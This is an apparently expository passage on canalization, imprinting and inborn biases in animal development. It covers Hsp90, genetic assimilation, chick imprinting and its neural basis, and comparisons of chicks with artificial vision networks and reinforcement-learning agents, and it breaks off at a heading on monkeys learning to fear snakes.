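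Hearing its own voice as an embryo therefore tunes the duckling to the mallard call and protects that preference from other calls it may hear. Normal experience does some of the canalizing. Genes still contribute, since the embryo needs a mallard's vocal organs and nervous system to make these sounds, but they act partly through what the embryo hears.

In the mallard, the trigger for approaching a mother stays constant because almost every embryo hears its own voice. A study that only exposed normal ducklings to chicken calls would show that the preference is robust, but not that it depends on this experience. Other preferences may depend less on the bird's own voice, as Balaban's chickens with quail brain tissue suggest.

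### Robustness without selection for the outcome

Waddington thought that natural selection produces canalization. If an intermediate form of a trait is best, selection should favour genes that keep development close to it. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, tested whether canalization needs this kind of selection.

They simulated animals with ten genes each. Every gene's product could raise or lower the activity of any gene, and a grid of numbers recorded the strength of each effect. This grid was the animal's genotype. If s_j(t) is the activity of gene j at step t, and w_ij is the effect of gene j on gene i, then the activity of gene i at the next step is

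s_i(t + 1) = f(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t))

The function f keeps the result between −1, for a fully repressed gene, and 1, for a fully active one. Development repeated this step until the activities stopped changing. The final pattern of activity was the animal's phenotype, its set of observable traits. An animal whose activities had not settled within 100 steps did not survive.

Each population began as 500 copies of one founder and evolved for 400 generations, with random mating and occasional mutation. To measure canalization, Siegal and Bergman changed one number in an animal's grid and recorded how much its final pattern changed. They did this ten times for each animal.

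The animals soon became less sensitive to mutation under strong selection for the founder's pattern. They also did so under weak selection, and when every stable pattern was equally acceptable. Canalization still evolved in a version where Siegal and Bergman let each pair keep producing offspring until one developed a stable pattern, so having many unstable offspring was no disadvantage. It was stronger in networks with more connections between genes.

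The only remaining requirement was that development settle on a pattern, whichever one it was. Networks that settle reliably also tend to resist mutations, so selecting for reliable settling made the populations more resistant, even as their patterns drifted over the generations. A trait's robustness is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured that particular trait.

The simulations measured resistance to mutation rather than to changes in the environment. Siegal and Bergman admit it is hard to imagine a natural case in which development must be stable but its outcome does not matter. Their closest example is a species that has just colonised a territory with almost unlimited resources. They argue that the requirement for stability can still drive canalization when selection also favours a particular outcome.

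### Hidden variation and Hsp90

If a network buffers genetic differences, damaging the network should expose them. *Channelling Evolution* describes later simulations in which Bergman and Siegal found this effect. Populations founded by animals with one of the ten genes disabled varied much more than populations with intact networks.

In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported a similar effect in living fruit flies. They studied Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their proper shape, including many that carry signals during development. When a mutation or a drug reduced Hsp90 function, some flies developed abnormal wings, eyes, legs or other parts. The kind of abnormality depended on the strain, which suggests that each strain already carried its own hidden genetic differences.

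Breeding from the abnormal flies supported this explanation. Their offspring had similar defects, and continued selection made the defects more common. Eventually, flies developed them even when Hsp90 worked normally. In later experiments, disrupting Hsp90 also revealed heritable variation in yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis*, according to *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*.

Another possibility was that low Hsp90 causes new mutations by releasing transposons, stretches of DNA that can move around the genome. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* argues that this probably does not explain the original results, because releasing transposons seems to take a much larger loss of Hsp90 than revealing hidden variation does.

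Environmental stress can reduce the available Hsp90 without any mutation or drug. Heat, for example, damages proteins throughout the cell, and Hsp90 binds to them, leaving less of it to support developmental signals. Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007), in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*, argue that this could speed up evolution. On their account, Hsp90 lets genetic variation build up without visible effect when conditions are good, and stress reveals it when new forms might be useful.

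Critics object that nearly all the released changes would be harmful, so natural selection could not build on them. Rutherford and colleagues reply that breeders have made some of these traits common in laboratory flies without the expected side effects. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, from 2025, presents reduced eye size as a released trait that is adaptive.

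Even if Hsp90 matters little for evolution, the fly experiments show that animals that look alike in ordinary conditions can develop differently under stress.

### Genetic assimilation

Waddington had earlier shown that selection can make an unusual response to the environment appear without its trigger. He exposed fruit fly embryos to ether vapour, and some developed a second thorax, the middle section of an insect's body. He bred from the flies that responded in each generation, and after about twenty generations some flies developed the second thorax without any ether. Waddington called this genetic assimilation.

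Selection on existing genetic differences can explain why the flies seem to have inherited a trait that their ancestors acquired. Suppose that, in the earlier equation, each fly's genes add a push between 0 and −0.1. Without ether, x settles between 1 and 0.95, so the flies look almost the same. Ether adds a push of −0.3, so flies whose genetic push is more negative than −0.085 pass the threshold of −0.385 and develop the other form.

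Breeding from these flies brings together variants from different parents, so over generations some flies inherit a larger combined push than any fly had at the start. Once a fly's genes alone push x past the threshold, it develops the other form without ether. The same explanation can account for the breeding experiments with low-Hsp90 flies.

Selection may not fully explain the ether result. Gottlieb cites experiments in which the untreated daughters of ether-treated mothers kept producing flies with the abnormality for several generations. He attributes this to a change in the cytoplasm, the material of the egg cell outside its nucleus.

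Genetic assimilation means that a trait's dependence on the environment can evolve. The second thorax was a reaction to ether in the first generation, but twenty generations later some flies developed it without ether.

### Why robustness and plasticity are not opposites

A developing animal can be both robust and plastic, because keeping one thing constant often requires changing another. Blood sugar stays within a narrow range only because the body keeps adjusting how much sugar it stores and releases as meals and exercise vary. *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles* uses this example to argue that canalization depends on plasticity.

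The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard coined the term phenotypic accommodation for how the rest of a body adjusts, without genetic mutation, when one part changes. Her best-known example is a goat born without working front legs that learned to walk on its hind legs. Its bones and muscles developed differently to suit the new posture. The goat could still move around because its behaviour and anatomy were plastic.

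Plasticity also relies on things that stay the same. Muscles grow with exercise in almost everyone, so the response is dependable even though muscle size varies. Bateson and Gluckman, in *Plasticity, Robustness, Development and Evolution*, therefore treat robustness and plasticity as processes that work together. *On the Reciprocally Causal and Constructive Nature of Developmental Plasticity and Robustness* argues that one mechanism can promote either, depending on context.

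It therefore matters which part of an animal a claim of robustness is about. Hunger can keep a bird's food intake fairly steady through the year because the bird changes what it eats and where it forages. This plastic foraging policy keeps intake steadier than a rigid one would.

### Is innateness the same as canalization?

The philosopher André Ariew proposed defining innateness as canalization. On his definition, a trait is innate for a given genotype to the degree that development produces it regardless of the starting conditions and what happens along the way. Limbs are highly innate by this standard because they develop normally in all but the harshest environments. Speaking French requires very specific experience, so it is not highly innate.

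The proposal improves on some alternatives. It is consistent with the fact that every trait needs an environment to develop, and it treats innateness as a matter of degree. It also distinguishes innateness from heritability, the share of the variation in a population that genetic differences explain. For example, nearly all people have opposable thumbs. If the few exceptions result from drugs their mothers took in pregnancy, the heritability of having thumbs is very low, even though thumbs develop reliably in almost any environment.

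In 2008 the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery objected that there is no single scale of independence from the environment. Their example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two North American birds. A male brown-headed cowbird's song depends rather little on hearing other males, while a song sparrow's depends on it a great deal. By that measure the cowbird's song is more innate. But females' responses affect a male cowbird's song much more than they affect the songs of most sparrows, which reverses the order, so neither bird's song is more canalized overall.

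Griffiths and Machery also pointed out that traits often depend on factors nobody would think to test. How much a mother rat licks her male pups affects their sexual performance as adults. Gottlieb cites an experiment in which chicks that could not see their toes for two days after hatching stared at mealworms instead of eating them. A trait may therefore seem canalized only because researchers have not found what it is sensitive to.

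The philosopher Stefan Linquist criticises Ariew's claim that canalization explains why a trait is stable. He argues that Waddington's landscape describes stability without supplying a mechanism, and that biologists regard canalization as something to be explained. This is a fair criticism of the landscape, but it is weaker against Ariew's definition of "innate", since the term could be a useful description even if it explained nothing.

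This account also has difficulty with nearly universal beliefs that people learn, such as that water quenches thirst. Ariew replies that universality is only evidence of canalization, which depends on the underlying developmental process. In *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, Ron Mallon and Jonathan Weinberg exclude such beliefs by adding the condition that the process producing an innate trait must be closed, meaning that it can lead to only one outcome or a few. Learning is open because the same process would have produced a different belief in a different world.

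Ariew also has defenders. Collins (2011), in *Innateness, canalization, and the modality-independence of language*, answers Griffiths and Machery by arguing from the fact that children can acquire language through either speech or sign. *Irretrievably confused?* also defends the canalization account against their criticisms, but finds other flaws in it and proposes that a trait is innate if the environment does not induce it. On this view, whether the environment induces a trait depends on which alternatives one compares. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill recommends that scientists state the range of environments whenever they call a trait innate.

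O'Neill's advice is sound, but once a scientist has stated the range, the word "innate" adds little. Griffiths and Machery are right that canalization cannot rank all traits on one scale, but it is still useful for describing how one trait responds to one kind of disturbance. For instance, the mallard's preference is canalized against exposure to a chicken's call only if the embryo has heard its own voice.

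Canalization during development also differs from resistance to later change, as the human smile shows.

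## Imprinting: how a crude inborn detector selects a learned target

Nearly every chick that hatches under a hen becomes attached to her, an outcome that looks strongly canalized, but a chick that hatches in a laboratory can become attached to a rotating red box. Through this process, called imprinting, a young animal rapidly learns from what it meets during a limited early period what to follow (filial imprinting) or what to court later in life (sexual imprinting).

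Filial imprinting in chicks starts with a predisposition, an unlearned bias that steers what the animal learns. A newly hatched chick tends to approach things that move and things with a head-like shape. In nature, this brings it close to the hen, where its brain stores her features. After about an hour it prefers her to other objects, and within a few days it avoids unfamiliar ones.

### What attracts an inexperienced chick

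Movement and sound are the features that most strongly attract an inexperienced chick to an object, according to *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists a preference for red, which is prominent on the heads of adult chickens.

The neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them patterns of moving dots. The chicks preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen to dots that moved in other ways, and dots that moved like a walking cat attracted them too. Chicks also favour objects that start moving by themselves, change speed, or travel along their long axis, as most animals do.

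Each of these cues is unreliable alone (a falling leaf also moves, for example), but combining them reduces false alarms. *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort in which several weak biases together guide an inexperienced animal.

Chicks also prefer a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken, to an artificial object. Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn took one apart and rearranged the pieces to find out what attracted the chicks. The results pointed to the head and neck, and later work narrowed this to the arrangement of the eyes and beak. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that the early evidence was mostly indirect. For example, chicks showed no preference between a whole stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box.

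The features are a proxy for "hen", whatever exactly they are. Chicks with this predisposition also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, suggests that such a broad bias can still help a lost chick if there are more chickens than predators nearby.

The preference for the stuffed fowl does not appear if a chick sits undisturbed in a dark incubator. Handling the chick, exposing it to light or playing it a hen's call brings the preference out, but only between about 10 and 40 hours after hatching. Handling and light carry no information about what a hen looks like, so the preference is innate in the sense Lorenz proposed in 1965, even though it depends on experience.

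Imprinting on an artificial object can also bring out an inborn preference. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018) trained chicks with a rotating red toy, which does not move like an animal. The training led the chicks to prefer dots that moved like a walking chick, although they had never seen one walk.

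Some of these biases are temporary. The attraction to objects that change speed, for example, fades after about two days. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* reports that an injection of thyroid hormone brought it back in female chicks. An inborn detector can therefore stop influencing behaviour while the attachment it helped to form continues.

### Separating the predisposition from the memory

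Horn, Brian McCabe and their colleagues in Cambridge found that a small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), stores information about the imprinting object. Chicks do not imprint if researchers remove the IMM on both sides before training. Blocking NMDA receptors there also prevents imprinting, with no detectable effect on the chicks' sight or movement.

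*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put information directly into the IMM by stimulating it with trains of electrical pulses at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for five hours in total. They then showed the chicks lights flashing at those two rates. The chicks approached the light that matched the pulses they had received. Stimulating two other visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

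The evidence for a separate predisposition came from damage to the same region. Horn and McCabe compared several experiments and found that IMM lesions abolished learned preferences for artificial objects such as a coloured box or cylinder. In chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl, the lesions only partly removed the preference. The remaining preference did not require a memory of the training, because inexperienced chicks are already biased towards the fowl.

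Chicks still have to learn to tell one hen from another. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, normal chicks can distinguish it from another with similar plumage. Chicks without an IMM still approach a hen because of their inborn bias, but they do not learn to tell the two fowl apart.

The drug DSP4, which depletes the chemical messenger noradrenaline in the brain, similarly separates imprinting from the predisposition. At a dose that impairs imprinting, it can delay the predisposition but does not abolish it. Testosterone injections strengthen the preference for the stuffed fowl. Other parts of the brain respond to social cues, such as the septum, which responds to lifelike motion. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* suggests that such areas help the chick judge the social importance of what it sees, while the IMM stores the memory.

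In Johnson and Horn's two-process theory, the predisposition directs the chick's attention to a suitable object, and a separate learning system then stores that object's features. In 1991 John Morton and Johnson proposed a similar theory of human face recognition, in which newborns' attraction to face-like patterns helps them learn particular faces.

### How the memory forms

Researchers usually measure imprinting by letting a chick choose between the familiar object and a new one. The preference score is the percentage of the chick's approach activity directed towards the familiar object, so a score of 50 means no preference.

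With a striking object, 15 minutes of exposure can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour of exposure gives about the same score in a choice test, but the resulting preference is harder to weaken. McCabe's 2026 review describes chicks that trained with either a red box or a blue cylinder and saw the other object the next day. Seeing the second object weakened the original preference, but less so in chicks that had trained for longer.

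Early in training, chicks briefly prefer something slightly new. In one experiment, chicks could press a pedal to see a red or a yellow stimulus. After 15 minutes with one colour they worked to see the other, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. With a real hen, this preference may lead a chick to look at her from several angles before it settles on her. Chicks also tend to treat two views as belonging together if they see them in quick succession, which would help them combine her front, back and sides.

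The memory also depends on sleep. Researchers trained chicks for two hours in total. From 5 to 11 hours after training began, they disturbed half of the chicks by slowly turning their running wheels for one minute every half-hour. These chicks later had an average preference score of 56, close to no preference. The chicks that rested during those hours and had the same disturbance afterwards scored 85.

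An animal can imprint on an abstract relation between objects as well as on their appearance. Ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred other matching pairs, even when the shapes were new, while those that imprinted on a mismatched pair preferred other mismatched pairs. Both groups inherited the ability to learn such relations, but their first experience determined which relation they preferred.

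### How the sensitive period opens and closes

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which an experience has much more effect than it would before or after. For filial imprinting in chicks, this period usually covers the first three days after hatching. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* describes how the thyroid hormone T3 helps to start it. T3 builds up in the brain before hatching, and more enters during imprinting. Chicks do not imprint if researchers block this inflow.

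The hormone can also reopen the period. Chicks that spent their first days in darkness could no longer imprint on day 4. An injection of T3 half an hour before training restored their ability on days 4 and 6, but not on day 8 or 10, so something besides a shortage of T3 must help to close the period. An injection on day 1, with no object to follow, prolonged the ability to learn, and those chicks could still imprint on day 8.

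Imprinting also leaves this ability open for longer. Chicks that imprinted on day 1 could learn a second object on day 4, when chicks kept in the dark without imprinting could not learn one. *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* (2024) found that imprinted chicks also adapted better when the rules of a task changed, and that the thyroid hormone T3 gave similar flexibility to chicks that had not imprinted.

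Yet biologists have long known that imprinting itself can end the sensitive period. The two findings are compatible because a chick can avoid an object that it is still able to learn about. Once attached to one thing, the chick stays close to it and avoids others, so it rarely gets the exposure it would need to form another attachment. McCabe points out that researchers identify the end of the sensitive period by this avoidance, which does not show whether the chick has lost the ability to learn.

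A neural network model by Patrick Bateson and Horn shows another way the first object can gain an advantage. The network has units that detect features, units that come to recognise objects, and units that control approach. Connections grow stronger when the units at both ends are active together, so the first object takes over a pathway from its features to approach. A later object has to compete with that pathway, and the model weakens old connections only a quarter as fast as it strengthens new ones. The model has no timer for the sensitive period, which ends as a result of this learning.

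Age still limits imprinting. A chick that finds nothing suitable can remain ready to imprint for a few extra days, but even thyroid hormone does not extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching. This flexibility is better for the chick than a period fixed by age alone, because the chick can still become attached if it first meets its mother late.

### Reversing a first attachment

Experiments with chicks have shown that an imprinted preference can change, though early accounts often described imprinting as irreversible. In one experiment, chicks lived with a green or a blue ball and quickly formed a strong preference for it. They then spent a long time with a ball of the other colour and came to prefer that one.

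The first attachment did not disappear. In another experiment, chicks switched to a second object, but their preference for the first returned after three days alone. To test whether they had forgotten both objects and fallen back on an inborn bias, Johan Bolhuis and Bateson reversed the order of two very different objects. Whichever object came first eventually regained its advantage.

Chicks can also go on to imprint on a third object, so their attachments are more changeable than their usual loyalty suggests. A normal chick stays loyal because it has little reason to spend hours with a replacement for its mother. The first object keeps an advantage, but researchers see it only if they continue testing after the chick appears to have switched. Testing straight after exposure to the second object would make it look as if later experience had erased the first attachment.

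### Sexual imprinting

Early experience can also determine what kind of animal an adult tries to mate with. In 1998 Keith Kendrick and colleagues reported an experiment in which goats raised newborn lambs and sheep raised newborn kids. The young grew up in groups that included both species.

As adults, the males strongly preferred to socialise and mate with females of the foster mother's species. The females also favoured the foster mother's species, but less strongly. Kendrick's team then kept the animals only with their own species. The females' preferences reversed within one to two years, but the males' had not reversed after three.

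The German ethologist Klaus Immelmann found a similar effect in zebra finches, small songbirds that learn about potential mates from the birds that raise them. He had Bengalese finches, another species, raise male zebra finches. As adults, the males preferred to court Bengalese finches. Some later lived and bred with females of their own species, but still courted Bengalese finches when they had a choice.

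Later experiments showed that a young male zebra finch's preference is not always settled when he leaves his foster parents. If he lives with a zebra finch female before courting a Bengalese finch, his preference may shift towards his own species. His first courtship seems to consolidate what he learned as a nestling, so a year with a new companion after that courtship may have less effect than a shorter time before it.

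Animals sometimes prefer something slightly different from what they learned in youth. Japanese quail of both sexes prefer first cousins to the birds they grew up with, and young males prefer females that look slightly different from their nestmates. Bateson suggested that this preference helps quail avoid mates that are too closely or too distantly related. Chickens also prefer slight novelty, but not if an early IMM lesion has prevented filial imprinting. The same early memory may therefore support two goals, since a chick uses it to find a familiar animal for protection and an adult uses it to choose a slightly different mate.

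### A minimal model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows how identical inborn equipment can produce different attachments. Let m be the chick's stored template of its companion, and let s be the appearance of the object in front of it. At each step, the template changes by

αwp(s − m)

Here α is the learning rate, w is how open the sensitive period is, and p is how strongly the inborn detector responds to the object. The difference between what the chick sees and its stored template is s − m, so each step moves the template towards the current object.

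Suppose the mother's appearance is 1, a box's is −1, and the template starts at 0. The learning rate is 0.5, and w starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 after each step, reaching 0 after the tenth. The detector responds to movement and head-like features, so it gives the mother a p of 1 and the moving box, which has no head, a p of 0.6.

In the first step, the mother moves the template by 0.5 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0), or 0.5. The box moves it by 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 × (−1 − 0), or −0.3. The table shows both runs.

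| Steps completed | Template with mother present | Template with moving box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.73 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 0.92 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 0.97 | −0.84 |

The two runs have the same detector and learning rule, and the period closes in the same way. Only the object differs, so one chick ends with a template close to its mother and the other with a template close to the box. If each chick approaches whatever best matches its template, the two now seek different things. Some AI researchers treat imprinting as a possible model for machine objectives because the detector works without information about any particular hen.

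The timing of experience also matters. If the box is present for the first five steps and the mother replaces it for the last five, the template ends at 0.24, slightly on the mother's side. If the mother arrives after the tenth step, the template stays at −0.84. A motionless box with a p of 0 would leave the template at 0 however long the chick looked at it.

The model simplifies imprinting in several ways. It has only one template, so a second object overwrites the first, whereas real chicks can return to their original attachment. Its sensitive period closes on a fixed schedule, even for a chick that has met nothing suitable. Making w fall only as the chick learns would keep the period open for such a chick, but the effect of age would then require another rule. The model also treats the detector as constant, whereas some of a chick's inborn biases need a trigger or fade within days.

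"Template" is also a simplification. In *Beyond Cognitive Templates*, Sung, Harris and colleagues argue that decades of research on animal recognition have not found a literal template in one place in the brain. They think recognition comes from several interacting processes. The IMM is necessary for imprinting, but that does not mean it contains a picture of the hen.

### Chicks and artificial networks in the same surroundings

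The template model assumes that the chick can recognise an object. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raises chicks and artificial systems with closely matched visual experience to study how that ability develops.

In Wood's 2013 experiment, chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, they chose between that object and an unfamiliar one. They recognised their object from 11 new ranges of viewpoint, even when the unfamiliar object was a closer pixel-by-pixel match to what they had seen in the first week.

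Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, recorded what a virtual animal saw as it moved through a simulated chamber. They used 10,000 of these images from each rearing condition to train convolutional networks, which have a built-in structure suited to images. The networks received no object labels during this training. Across five learning methods, average accuracy on new views ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

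The built-in structure accounted for part of this result. An untrained 10-layer network scored 60.1%, and an untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%. The most successful learning method raised the 10-layer network to 88.9% but improved the 34-layer network by only about four percentage points, so the network with more initial structure finished with the lower score.

This is good evidence that even a chamber with one object offers enough information to learn to recognise it from new angles, but weaker evidence that chicks learn in the same way. The researchers used labelled images to train a simple classifier that read the answer from each network. A chick has no labels, and it must be motivated to approach the object.

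Some of the visual structure present at hatching may itself come from learning. Before an animal hatches or is born, bursts of activity called retinal waves sweep across its retina. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves from recordings of chicks and used them to train transformers, which are networks with less built-in visual structure. The networks' early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes. This is similar to Gottlieb's finding that ducklings needed to hear sounds in the egg, but the study compared the networks' organisation with that of newborn brains and did not test whether the networks behaved like chicks.

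Some of chicks' expectations about objects are hard to change with visual experience after hatching. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) tested 16 chicks in two experiments. One group lived in a virtual world where hidden objects reappeared in the wrong place. The chicks still searched as if the objects stayed where they had disappeared.

Recognising an object does not explain why a chick becomes attached to it. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied attachment by putting 312 artificial agents in virtual copies of the 2013 chambers. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that brought more reward. They were rewarded for finding something new and had no inborn bias towards movement or faces. After training, the researchers stopped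 the agents' learning and tested them.

| Result | Chicks | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the imprinting object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object across new views | 87% | 5% |

The agents varied much more than the chicks, even when they had the same learning method and were trained in the same chamber. About a fifth of them preferred the unfamiliar object because its image was closer to the images from their training. When the laboratory later changed the backgrounds as well, none of its agents solved the task.

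The chicks' consistency fits the idea that inborn biases channel their learning. But Pak and colleagues did not test whether adding such biases would make the agents more consistent. The agents also had a very simple visual network, so their lack of inborn biases may explain only part of the difference.

An earlier experiment shows how a preference for novelty can produce attachment to something familiar. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), Lee, Wood and Wood rewarded agents for seeing things they could not predict and penalised movement slightly. In a plain white chamber, a companion that moved at random was the least predictable thing in view, so an agent learned to approach it. After the researchers turned off learning, the agents preferred their old companion to one with a new colour or shape.

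The same method produced grouping. For agents that had grown up with companions, the distance to the nearest neighbour was later 0.40 times what random placement would give. For agents that had grown up alone, it was 1.19 times, so they did not group.

The agents' reward function favoured unpredictable sights, not a particular companion. The companion was a good source of such sights during training, and the agents kept approaching it afterwards because their policy could no longer change. Lee and colleagues note that if learning had continued, the agents would have gone on looking for unpredictable things. A chick's attachment is more durable, because it can survive while the chick continues to learn and can even return after the chick has formed another attachment.

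## What learning changes in inborn drives, tastes and fears

A newly hatched chick is ready to follow something, and it learns what to follow. Other inborn tendencies are more specific from the start. A rat finds very salty water disgusting at the first taste, and a mouse runs from a dark shape growing overhead even if it has never met a hawk. Experience can contradict such a tendency, for instance when the shape repeatedly proves harmless.

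If an animal's behaviour changes after learning, the inborn reaction itself may have changed, different conditions may now trigger it, or the animal may have learned something that suppresses a reaction that is still intact. These possibilities can produce the same behaviour, so researchers distinguish them by testing whether the old reaction can return and by looking for the part of the brain that changed.

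### Trained pigs that went back to rooting

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television by giving them food whenever they performed the desired behaviour. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they reported having trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species this way and described a pattern among their failures.

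Animal trainers taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each food reward. At first a pig did this quickly, but over the following weeks it began to drop the coin on the way, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually it needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. This happened with one pig after another. A raccoon that had learned to put a single coin in a box would not let go when it had two, and spent minutes rubbing them together. About a fifth of the chickens trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide dragged them into the cage and pounded them on the floor.

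Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash it, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects by hammering them. The Brelands called trained animals' return to these movements instinctive drift. Poor motivation does not explain the drift, because it got worse when the animals were hungrier.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compared the drift to Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that regularly comes before food starts to trigger some of the behaviour that food triggers. This would explain why a pig carried coins well for weeks before it began to root them, since it would first have had to learn that coins go with food. Inborn triggers probably helped too, since most of the chickens that grabbed capsules began only when the capsules came rolling towards them.

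On this reading, the rooting movement stayed the same, and a new object also came to trigger it. The pig's liking for food need not have changed either. But the pig got less food by rooting, and an animal that repeated whatever brought the most food would have gone back to carrying the object. Some inborn reactions can therefore control behaviour without going through the reward function.

The Brelands were commercial trainers, and their report has no comparison groups and few counts. It is good evidence that instinctive drift happens in several species, but it gives little indication of how often.

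### A salt cue that changed value overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used 12 female rats to study a drive that depends on the state of the body. When one metal lever slid into the cage with a particular sound, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

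After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that cause a severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt, and the rats went to it at once, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When the researchers later gave them the salt water again, the rats licked their lips and paws as they normally do for sugar. Several days after their sodium returned to normal, the lever had lost much of its attraction.

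The rats had only unpleasant memories of this salt, so they could not have learned from experience that the lever was worth approaching. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the pull of a cue that comes just before salt is

V = r + log κ

where r is the value the rat learned in training and κ (kappa) represents its present bodily state. The full version also adds the value of later events. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. To take invented numbers, if r is −2, then V is −2 in a normal rat. If a sodium shortage raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and V becomes +1.

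The equation describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. A general boost to motivation would also have changed the rats' response to the other levers, so κ has to apply to salt in particular. This requires the rat to remember that the lever goes with saltiness, not just with something bad.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a model that deals with bodily need more directly, through a drive function that tracks how far the body is from its proper level. Suppose the proper sodium level is 10 units, and reward is the amount by which a mouthful reduces the distance from 10. A mouthful that adds 3 units to a body at 4 reduces the distance from 6 to 3, for a reward of +3. Under the same rule, that mouthful takes a body already at 10 up to 13, for a reward of −3, so the reward from salt can change with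 the body's state while the rule stays fixed.

Recordings from rats' brains fit this account. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons fell below its resting level when rats with enough sodium tasted salt. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. The paper suggests that salt may be the only food that can switch fully from punishment to reward. Smaller shifts are common, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of food becoming more rewarding when an animal is hungry and warmth when it is cold.

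In rats, the rule that relates salt to need is more likely to be fixed than the dislike of strong salt. An observer who tested rats only when they were not short of salt could conclude that the dislike itself was fixed.

Not all learned behaviour updates so quickly. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats had to perform an action to get salt. When deprived of salt, the rats did not perform the action until they had tasted salt again. Robinson and Berridge think a distinct physical cue, such as the lever, explains the faster change in their own experiment. A change in an inborn drive may therefore alter some of an animal's learned values at once and leave others out of date.

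### Tastes with sickness, noises with shock

An animal can also be unable, or barely able, to learn certain things. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection and shocked the feet of others. Later they tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. The rats made ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

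This crossed pattern can't be explained by tastes being easier to notice, because the shocked rats would then have avoided the taste too. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, so his group repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues and got the same result.

Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the original study had no control groups. Illness might make a rat wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises, even if the rat hasn't connected either event to a particular cue. Domjan and his student Van Miller found both effects, but they were gone within six hours. In a stricter experiment, they gave every conditioned rat both shock and illness on different days, with only one of the two following the rat's cue. A single pairing of taste with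 illness, or of light with shock, still stopped nearly all drinking when the cue returned. Pairing taste with shock, or light with illness, had no detectable effect.

Adult rats may have learned from many meals that stomach trouble follows food. To test this, Domjan and colleagues used newborn rats, whose eyes and ears are still closed, so they replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. Even one-day-old pups connected taste with illness and texture with shock. Pups that young have had little chance to learn this since birth, although Gottlieb's ducklings showed that experience before birth can matter too.

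When Miller put saccharin into the mouths of rats that had been ill after tasting it, they gaped and shook their heads at the sweet taste, as rats normally do at bitter ones. Rats that had been shocked after a noise froze when they heard it. Gaping and freezing are both inborn reactions, and learning gave each a new trigger. The inborn bias makes some triggers easier to acquire than others, but under other conditions rats do learn to avoid a taste that comes before shock.

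### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes

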